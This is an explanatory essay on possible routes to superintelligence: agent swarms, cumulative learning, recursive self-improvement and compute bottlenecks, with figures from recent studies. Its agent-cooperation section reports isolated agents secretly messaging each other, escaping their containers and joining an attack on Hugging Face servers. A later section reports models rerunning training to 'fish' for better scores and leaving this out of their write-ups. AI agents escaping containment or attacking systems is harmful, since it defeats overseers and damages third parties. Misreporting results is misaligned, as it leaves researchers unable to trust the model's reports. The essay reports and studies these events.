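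The argument has more force against an AI that works alone. Even if it had already read everything, it would still need to run experiments using other people's equipment. But the AI need not be a single mind. Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between one agent and a hundred that pursue the same goal, and a large enough population of AI systems could have its own culture.

### Institutions as superintelligences

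E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. No worker could learn everything about making a car, so managers gave each one the information about the whole production process that they judged the worker most needed. The workers then found improvements to their own steps.

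I. J. Good's definition compares a machine with individual people, and many institutions would meet that standard on the tasks they are built for. They don't count as ASI, because an ASI has to outperform large groups of people, and institutions are such groups.

Weyl argues that AI systems separated from people are less useful, because they have no part in how people work, and more dangerous, because they lack the feedback that keeps a system stable. The Kaizen example supports the claim about usefulness, at least for work where the people doing it know things that nobody has written down. It doesn't show that AI will always need people to supply that knowledge.

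### What AI inherits

Genewein and colleagues compare three ways in which human abilities grew with ways in which AI systems could improve.

| Process | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Slow changes to genes, with little effect on recent gains | Direct changes to code, chips and other parts of the design |
| Cultural | Books, tools and teaching, a main cause of recent gains | Programs, proofs, notes and training data that later systems can reuse |
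| Cooperative | Specialisation, which frees time and resources for more specialisation | So far mostly many copies working in parallel, with little real specialisation |

The largest difference is in the genetic row. People have had nearly the same brain throughout recorded history, while developers can redesign an AI system in months. Genewein and colleagues therefore think design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people since our species appeared. But a system can also improve a lot through culture alone. AlphaZero became superhuman by learning from its own earlier games, with no change to its design.

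Scientists now spend decades reaching the frontier of one field, but an AI system is trained on the written record almost all at once. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 4,400 years to read the 260 billion tokens used to train even a small model, Talkie-1930.

Exact copying removes the loss in Henrich's model. For the harder skill, with an α of 8 and a β of 1, the formula gives a gain of about 1.8 per generation in a group of 10,000. If copies lose nothing, α is zero and the gain rises to about 9.8, more than five times as much. An AI generation could also be far shorter than a human one. But copying doesn't create improvements. If every copy also behaves identically, β is zero as well and the skill never changes. A population of AI systems would still have to try different things and recognise which ones worked, and exact copying would preserve mistakes as well as skills.

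AI systems can also share experience more directly than people can. People have to pass on what they know through what Genewein and colleagues call "low bandwidth bottlenecks", as when a surgeon explains in words an operation that took years to master. They suggest that AI systems could instead replay many lifetimes of experience to train one specialist, then run as many copies of it as the work requires. This is still mostly hypothetical, because the weights of today's models stay fixed after training.

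The largest gap in what AI inherits is knowledge that people never wrote down. Henrich notes that even a perfect learner would make mistakes when copying a skill, because watching someone work reveals only part of what they know. A net-maker adjusts to the feel of the fibre, for example, but a video shows only the movement. An experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is about to get worse has similar knowledge, as does a chemist who knows which published procedures don't work.

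AI systems with robot bodies or access to laboratories could learn some of this through practice, but probably slowly at first, because they couldn't speed up physical processes. But once one robot had learned to make a good net, every other robot of the same design could have the skill by the next day.

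## What large groups of AI agents can achieve

A company that has one good AI agent can run thousands of copies of it on the same problem. Genewein and colleagues list such groups as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. Thirty thousand agents, each as good as a human expert and ten times as fast, would do 300,000 person-years of work in a year, which is the amount in their definition of ASI. No single agent would have to be superintelligent, but the agents would have to work together at least as well as 30,000 well-coordinated experts, and it is far from clear that they could.

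### Dividing, checking and combining work

A lead agent often splits the job into parts, creates an agent for each part and assembles the results. Anthropic built Claude's Research feature this way so that several agents can search for different information at the same time. In groups without a leader, the agents either message each other or work alone until a program collects their answers.

The best way to combine agents' results depends on the task. Agents can vote on a question that has one short answer. If a verifier can check the answers, the group needs only one success. Combining work on a large computer program is harder, because parts that each work alone can still fail when joined.

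Most of these arrangements rely on written instructions to models not trained to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to last, so early experiments may understate what later groups can do.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive achievement of a large group so far is the 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

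1. On 1 September, staff set separate groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and on some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flow never breaks down, and others tried to prove that it can.
2. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
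4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. If all had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

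The credit is in dispute. Smithsonian magazine reports that two mathematicians were working on a similar breakthrough and that OpenAI's models might have used their data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release.

The proof is strong evidence that a large group of agents can do what generations of specialists could not, but weaker evidence that the group succeeded because of its size. OpenAI has not reported what one agent or a hundred would have achieved with the same model and number of tokens. The model was also much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and staff replaced it with a better version during the work. People chose the problem, noticed which result was promising and moved the agents accordingly.

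### Intelligence as a social process

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect groups to matter more than any single system. They call the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They think each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of joining minds, such as language, writing or bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system as a whole could do far more than the scribe.

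They expect AI to develop in a similar way, with intelligence growing "like a city". An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could divide its own part in the same way. These groups would need institutions with fixed roles, just as a court has a judge and a jury no matter who fills those positions. People would fill some of the roles.

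Their other argument comes from experiments on reasoning models. In an earlier study, Evans and others found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate, questioning and correcting their own reasoning from several points of view. Nobody trained the models to do this. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the models' reasoning became more accurate.

This finding also counts against the need for large groups, because if one model can hold a useful debate inside its own reasoning, developers can get part of the benefit of a group without running one. The historical argument has a similar weakness. People need institutions partly because nobody can read everything or share memories directly, and those limits are much looser for AI. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) states the idea more cautiously, saying that AGI "may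 arrive" through societies of agents.

Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied to Evans and his co-authors in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups also produce collective stupidity, and that academic science gets less and less in return for its growing effort. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, which Holme does not claim to know, neither people nor agents will get much further. The proofs of 2026 suggest that agents have not reached such a limit in mathematics, but Holme is right that analogies with human society can't settle the question.

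### Whether more agents can solve harder problems

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents clearly add speed, since a group can solve many problems at once, but add much less intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains in intelligence shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he says the data are more limited than he would like.

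However, speed and intelligence are not entirely separate. If a group of agents solves in four days a problem that would take one agent about 100 years of non-stop work, it has done something the single agent would never do in practice. Naam's argument is more convincing where a problem doesn't divide into parts.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on six kinds of task. Both had the same tools, instructions and total computing power, and the comparison covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

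| Task | Arrangement | Result compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A lead agent divides and checks the work | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing | Agents message each other directly | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game | Any of the four group arrangements | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because each can study different figures. In the planning task, each step must be consistent with all the earlier ones, but the agents split the history and the computing budget among themselves. By the researchers' measure, mistakes grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked their work before combining it.

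Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The Navier–Stokes result fits this pattern, since a single agent would almost certainly have failed. But the formula Kim and colleagues fitted explains only 37% of the variation in performance. They also held computing power fixed, so they did not test what a company can gain by paying for more agents.

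Adding agents can reduce performance, partly because of the communication it requires. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. Performance rose and then fell. On logical problems, an older model, Llama 3.1, became about 27% less accurate as the group grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found that gains could level off or reverse.

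Newer models cooperate better, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the independent agents had to search the core code, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so cooperation mainly changed where the agents looked. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise.

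Groups did worse when the agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and every group produced a bad one. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell steeply as the group grew. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their changes.

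Some models cooperate without being asked. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages. Some formed teams and escaped their containers, the closed environments they ran in, and about 700 joined an attack on servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) followed up with a controlled test in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. They gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions and let each copy look up eight values of each function, so five agents who shared everything could see up to 40 values of each function instead of eight.

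The researchers mentioned a message board in the instructions but did not tell the agents to use it. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0.5. Two OpenAI models gained about 0.1, and the other ten models gained little or nothing. Argon gained the most even though it wrote fewer messages than GPT-6 Astra, so sending more messages was not enough to produce a larger gain. Agents communicated more when their problems overlapped and least when they could learn the most alone, as people tend to do.

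### Steps that have to follow one another

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 days, and 5 of those days consist of steps that have to follow one another. Any number of agents can share the other 95 days of work, but the job will still take at least 5 days. The group can therefore never be more than 20 times as fast as one agent. If *s* is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and *n* is the number of agents, the greatest possible speed-up is

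$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

With *s* at 5%, ten agents are at most 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents 16.8 times, and 10,000 agents 19.96 times. The last 9,900 agents add less than a fifth to the speed, even before counting the time spent coordinating them.

This rule, known as Amdahl's law, limits only the gains from adding more agents. Faster agents would shorten the sequential steps too, except where those steps involve waiting for something like a laboratory experiment.

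In many projects, what to try next depends on earlier results. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates such work as a network in which a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. A typical simulated task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, the size of a real search for a better way to pretrain a language model. If every step took equally long, unlimited agents could finish at most about 43 times as fast as one, because the layers must be done in order. The limit is lower in Chai's simulation, where steps in the deepest layer take ten times as long as those in the first. The best result of the real search lay 94% of the way down, so a group that tried only the early steps would have missed it.

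### Agents that make the same mistakes

Averaging over many agents removes only the errors that differ between them, as with the advisers who answered yes-or-no questions. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, the variance formula for those advisers implies that *n* agents are worth this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 agents are equivalent to 10,000 divided by 100.99, or about 99, independent agents. A hundred agents would be equivalent to about 50, and a million to just under 100. Past a certain point, reducing the correlation helps far more than adding agents.

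The correlation between copies of one model is probably much higher than 0.01 on many tasks. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When researchers told another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

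The formula applies to averages, and roughly to votes. It doesn't apply to a search with a verifier, where one success is enough, but similarity between agents still lowers the chance of success there. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof. If 10,000 agents search independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If they fall into 100 sets, and the agents within each set all do the same thing, the chance is only about 10%. So it probably mattered that OpenAI gave its groups different versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches.

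Groups of agents can also fail to pool what each member knows. In another Anthropic test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of people often fail in the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows.

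### Building up knowledge over generations

Human groups became capable largely by passing on knowledge, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do the same. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, 2024) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning could improve over several generations if their training balanced learning from others with learning on their own.

Results with language models depend heavily on the model and the setting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could donate to one another. The most successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. The simulated societies in *TerraLingua* (2026) built on earlier inventions and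 formed institutions under some conditions, but collapsed or stopped developing under others.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much knowledge is lost when one agent hands over to another. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds, or "lives", of a game and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough for the rules of any of the games.

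All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four lives. A rule might become clear only to an agent that compared several lives, and by then the notes had left out details of the earlier ones. When each writer could read the full record of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Changing agents did not reduce learning if the next agent received the full record.

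Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries, and groups of AI agents can avoid that by keeping the original records. Human culture lacks this advantage because a person cannot leave a complete record of a lifetime's experience. But the records of 10,000 agents would be far too long for each agent to read, so a large group would still have to choose what to pass on. In the human experiment that inspired Liu's, chains of players who left each other messages learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing alone, so today's models may also write worse notes than people do.

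### Who checks the whole

A group can also work carefully on every part of a task and neglect the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

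Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two less capable ones. The teams' programs also cost less to use, so the gap partly reflects a different trade-off between catching cases and limiting cost. But records of the agents' work show that the teams often made this trade-off without examining it. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically account for 84% of the gap. Most coders on the teams kept to their own part of the program, as their instructions implied they should.

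More capable models do not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The lack of checking also explained less of the difference on this task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

The most effective approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Making every coder responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review each other's work, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

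## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

AI research is one of the jobs that groups of agents could take over. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion describes a loop in which a better AI system does more research on AI, the research produces a still better system, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls any such loop recursive self-improvement, whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it.

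AI systems could design better chips, make pretraining more efficient, adjust their own weights or improve the harness that connects them to their tools. New chips take years to reach data centres, so most of the debate is about software, meaning anything that gets more out of the same hardware.

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, the agents' total was still below the human total. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but the amount of AI labour is growing fast. Good thought self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but each round of improvement could also add less than the one before.

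### When the loop gains speed

Suppose AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

1. To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 1/*r*. Each doubling therefore takes that many times as much work as the last.
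2. After each doubling, twice as many AI researchers are available to do the work.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra researchers gives the time each doubling takes compared with the last:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

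| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, or about a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 20 months |

With *r* at 2, the formula also implies that infinitely many more doublings would fit into the three weeks after the tenth. Nobody expects that to happen. One reason it wouldn't, Ord explains, is that each trip around the loop takes time, because someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls this the generation time, and proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In the example, the tenth doubling would take about eight days. If training a new model still took three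 months, progress could not follow the formula that far, although it could remain faster than exponential for a while.

The formula gives the number of AI researchers but not how good each one is. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI could work on making its successors smarter as well as cheaper.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, their efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. If total research effort doubles in the same year, *r* is 1.6, but if effort triples, *r* is only 1. Patel and Han's estimate for algorithms and data is lower, at 1.9-fold a year, which would make *r* about 0.9 if effort doubled. Modest errors in either growth rate can therefore change whether the estimate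 of *r* is above or below 1.

Epoch AI has estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth compared progress in AI software with growth in the number of people working on it, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. Their simulations gave a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These percentages mostly reflect the range they chose for *r*, so they are closer to informed judgment than to measurement.

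All of these estimates for AI share a weakness. The computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to people was due to hardware. If AI labour grew very rapidly while hardware stayed fixed, *r* would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities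 Index, and they compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

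In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

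Outsiders largely have to take METR's word for the attribution to AI, the most important part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and its reason was that this evidence could help other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR took no payment, which makes its word somewhat more credible, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

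The finding surprised people who had been following the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models in METR's data make it much less plausible that there was only a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reach that conclusion.

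Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed an early warning threshold.

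### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

First, progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, 3.75-fold a year for hardware and spending together and threefold for algorithms, lead to a similar figure of about 3.2 times.

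Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling output with labour alone then takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 times. The third step raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

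The agreement is interesting but not very strong evidence. Cotra's figure depends on the square-root assumption, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, but there is little reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

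Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result does not show whether it will compound. A company that adopts good AI tools can double its pace once, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* were 0.5, the extra speed would then fade as ideas became harder to find. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without ever-larger additions of people and hardware, and one year of data is too little to show whether that is happening. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is consistent with such a loop, but also with a company catching up after two years of problems.

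### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Full automation would require AI to do every part of research, including the parts that depend on judgment, which researchers often call "taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one component of taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. Models and human experts worked on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment, a fixed coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to design the next one. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of real time.

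Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 could reach the same score with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% confidence interval for the compute advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the lead could be small. Among the leading models, this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

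Models have become much quicker at finding a good result, but the scores they reach by the end of their attempts have not accelerated in the same way and still double about every 14.6 months. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick one worth solving.

AI does worse on that question. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but fell far short on concrete approaches. A good idea that no person had would score poorly on this measure, so the result is better evidence that models think differently from researchers than that they think worse. When Anthropic tested how well models judge safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared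 with an estimated 77% for people.

To measure abilities that matter for research, METR has also asked models to design new tests of AI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Part of the problem is that nothing scores such work automatically during training.

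Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

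Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but Sol's method also slowed training, and at equal training times the figure was 15%. The gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would have to check everything such an AI researcher reported, which would use up much of the time it saved.

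Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training and still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. However, the test covers only one method, and the two models that hadn't already seen it in training were no longer the best available when the results appeared. Repeating the test fairly with newer models requires a discovery more recent than their training data.

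Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division of abilities. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. A researcher who has good ideas can test many more of them if agents write the code and run the experiments. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal. It still can't do research alone, so the growth model that assumes full automation does not yet apply.

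### Ideas that become harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the standard evidence for diminishing returns to research. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity was falling in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

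In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a machine that is somewhat better at research may not produce a successor that is better by the same proportion. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks that more intelligence can't remove, and to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He thinks such a dramatic prediction needs much stronger support than its defenders have given.

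Diminishing returns alone do not prevent acceleration, because the growth model includes them. Even when *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last. For progress to accelerate, the number of researchers has to grow faster than the work does. Chips are a surprisingly favourable example. Their density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. For the economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and his co-authors imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Direct estimates for AI software fall somewhere in between.

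The evidence from chess also depends on the scale. Each doubling of a program's speed adds about 60 Elo points. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, and every 60 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.4. Progress is therefore linear in ratings but exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, which weakens Thorstad's argument and, equally, any claim that intelligence will grow exponentially.

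In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace, because steady gains require exponentially growing resources.

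Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment six weeks later is evidence against that. The assessment doesn't refute his estimate of the feedback loop's strength, since even a weak loop would produce some acceleration. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed, but Anthropic redacted the most relevant data.

A comparison with mathematics, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also drawn, is another answer to the sceptics. The problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, after using up the easy ideas, were by definition hard. Yet AI solved a third of the 100 most-discussed within six months of becoming good enough. A field's slow progress under human researchers is therefore a poor guide to its progress under AI, at least when the AI is much better than people or much more plentiful.

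The comparison with mathematics is of limited help for AI research. A proof needs no experiment, and a computer can check it with little computation. A new training method may look promising on paper but fail on a large model, and finding out can cost millions of dollars. The many solutions show that AI could clear a backlog of problems, but not that each solution made the next one easier.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

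Computing power is where the optimists and sceptics disagree most sharply. If research needs large experiments, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. Two simple formulas for research output are

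$$Y = \sqrt{LC} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/C}$$

The first is Cotra's assumption and has an elasticity of 1. The second has an elasticity of 0.5, so labour is a worse substitute for computing. In the table, *C* stays at 1 and only labour increases.

| Research labour | Output with elasticity 1 | Output with elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
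| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |

Under the second formula, no amount of labour could more than double output, so an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would be impossible, however good the agents' code.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research compute, labour and computing appeared to replace each other easily. When they allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, labour and computing were each of little use without the other. The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and the bottleneck loosens as research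 advances; if methods have to be tested at full size, experiments need more compute with every generation of models.

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, which makes small experiments a less reliable guide. But a researcher with better taste wastes less computing power. An advantage of 2.3 times on TasteVal is equivalent to 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, which would raise output by about half under the square-root formula. The gains from better taste are limited, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

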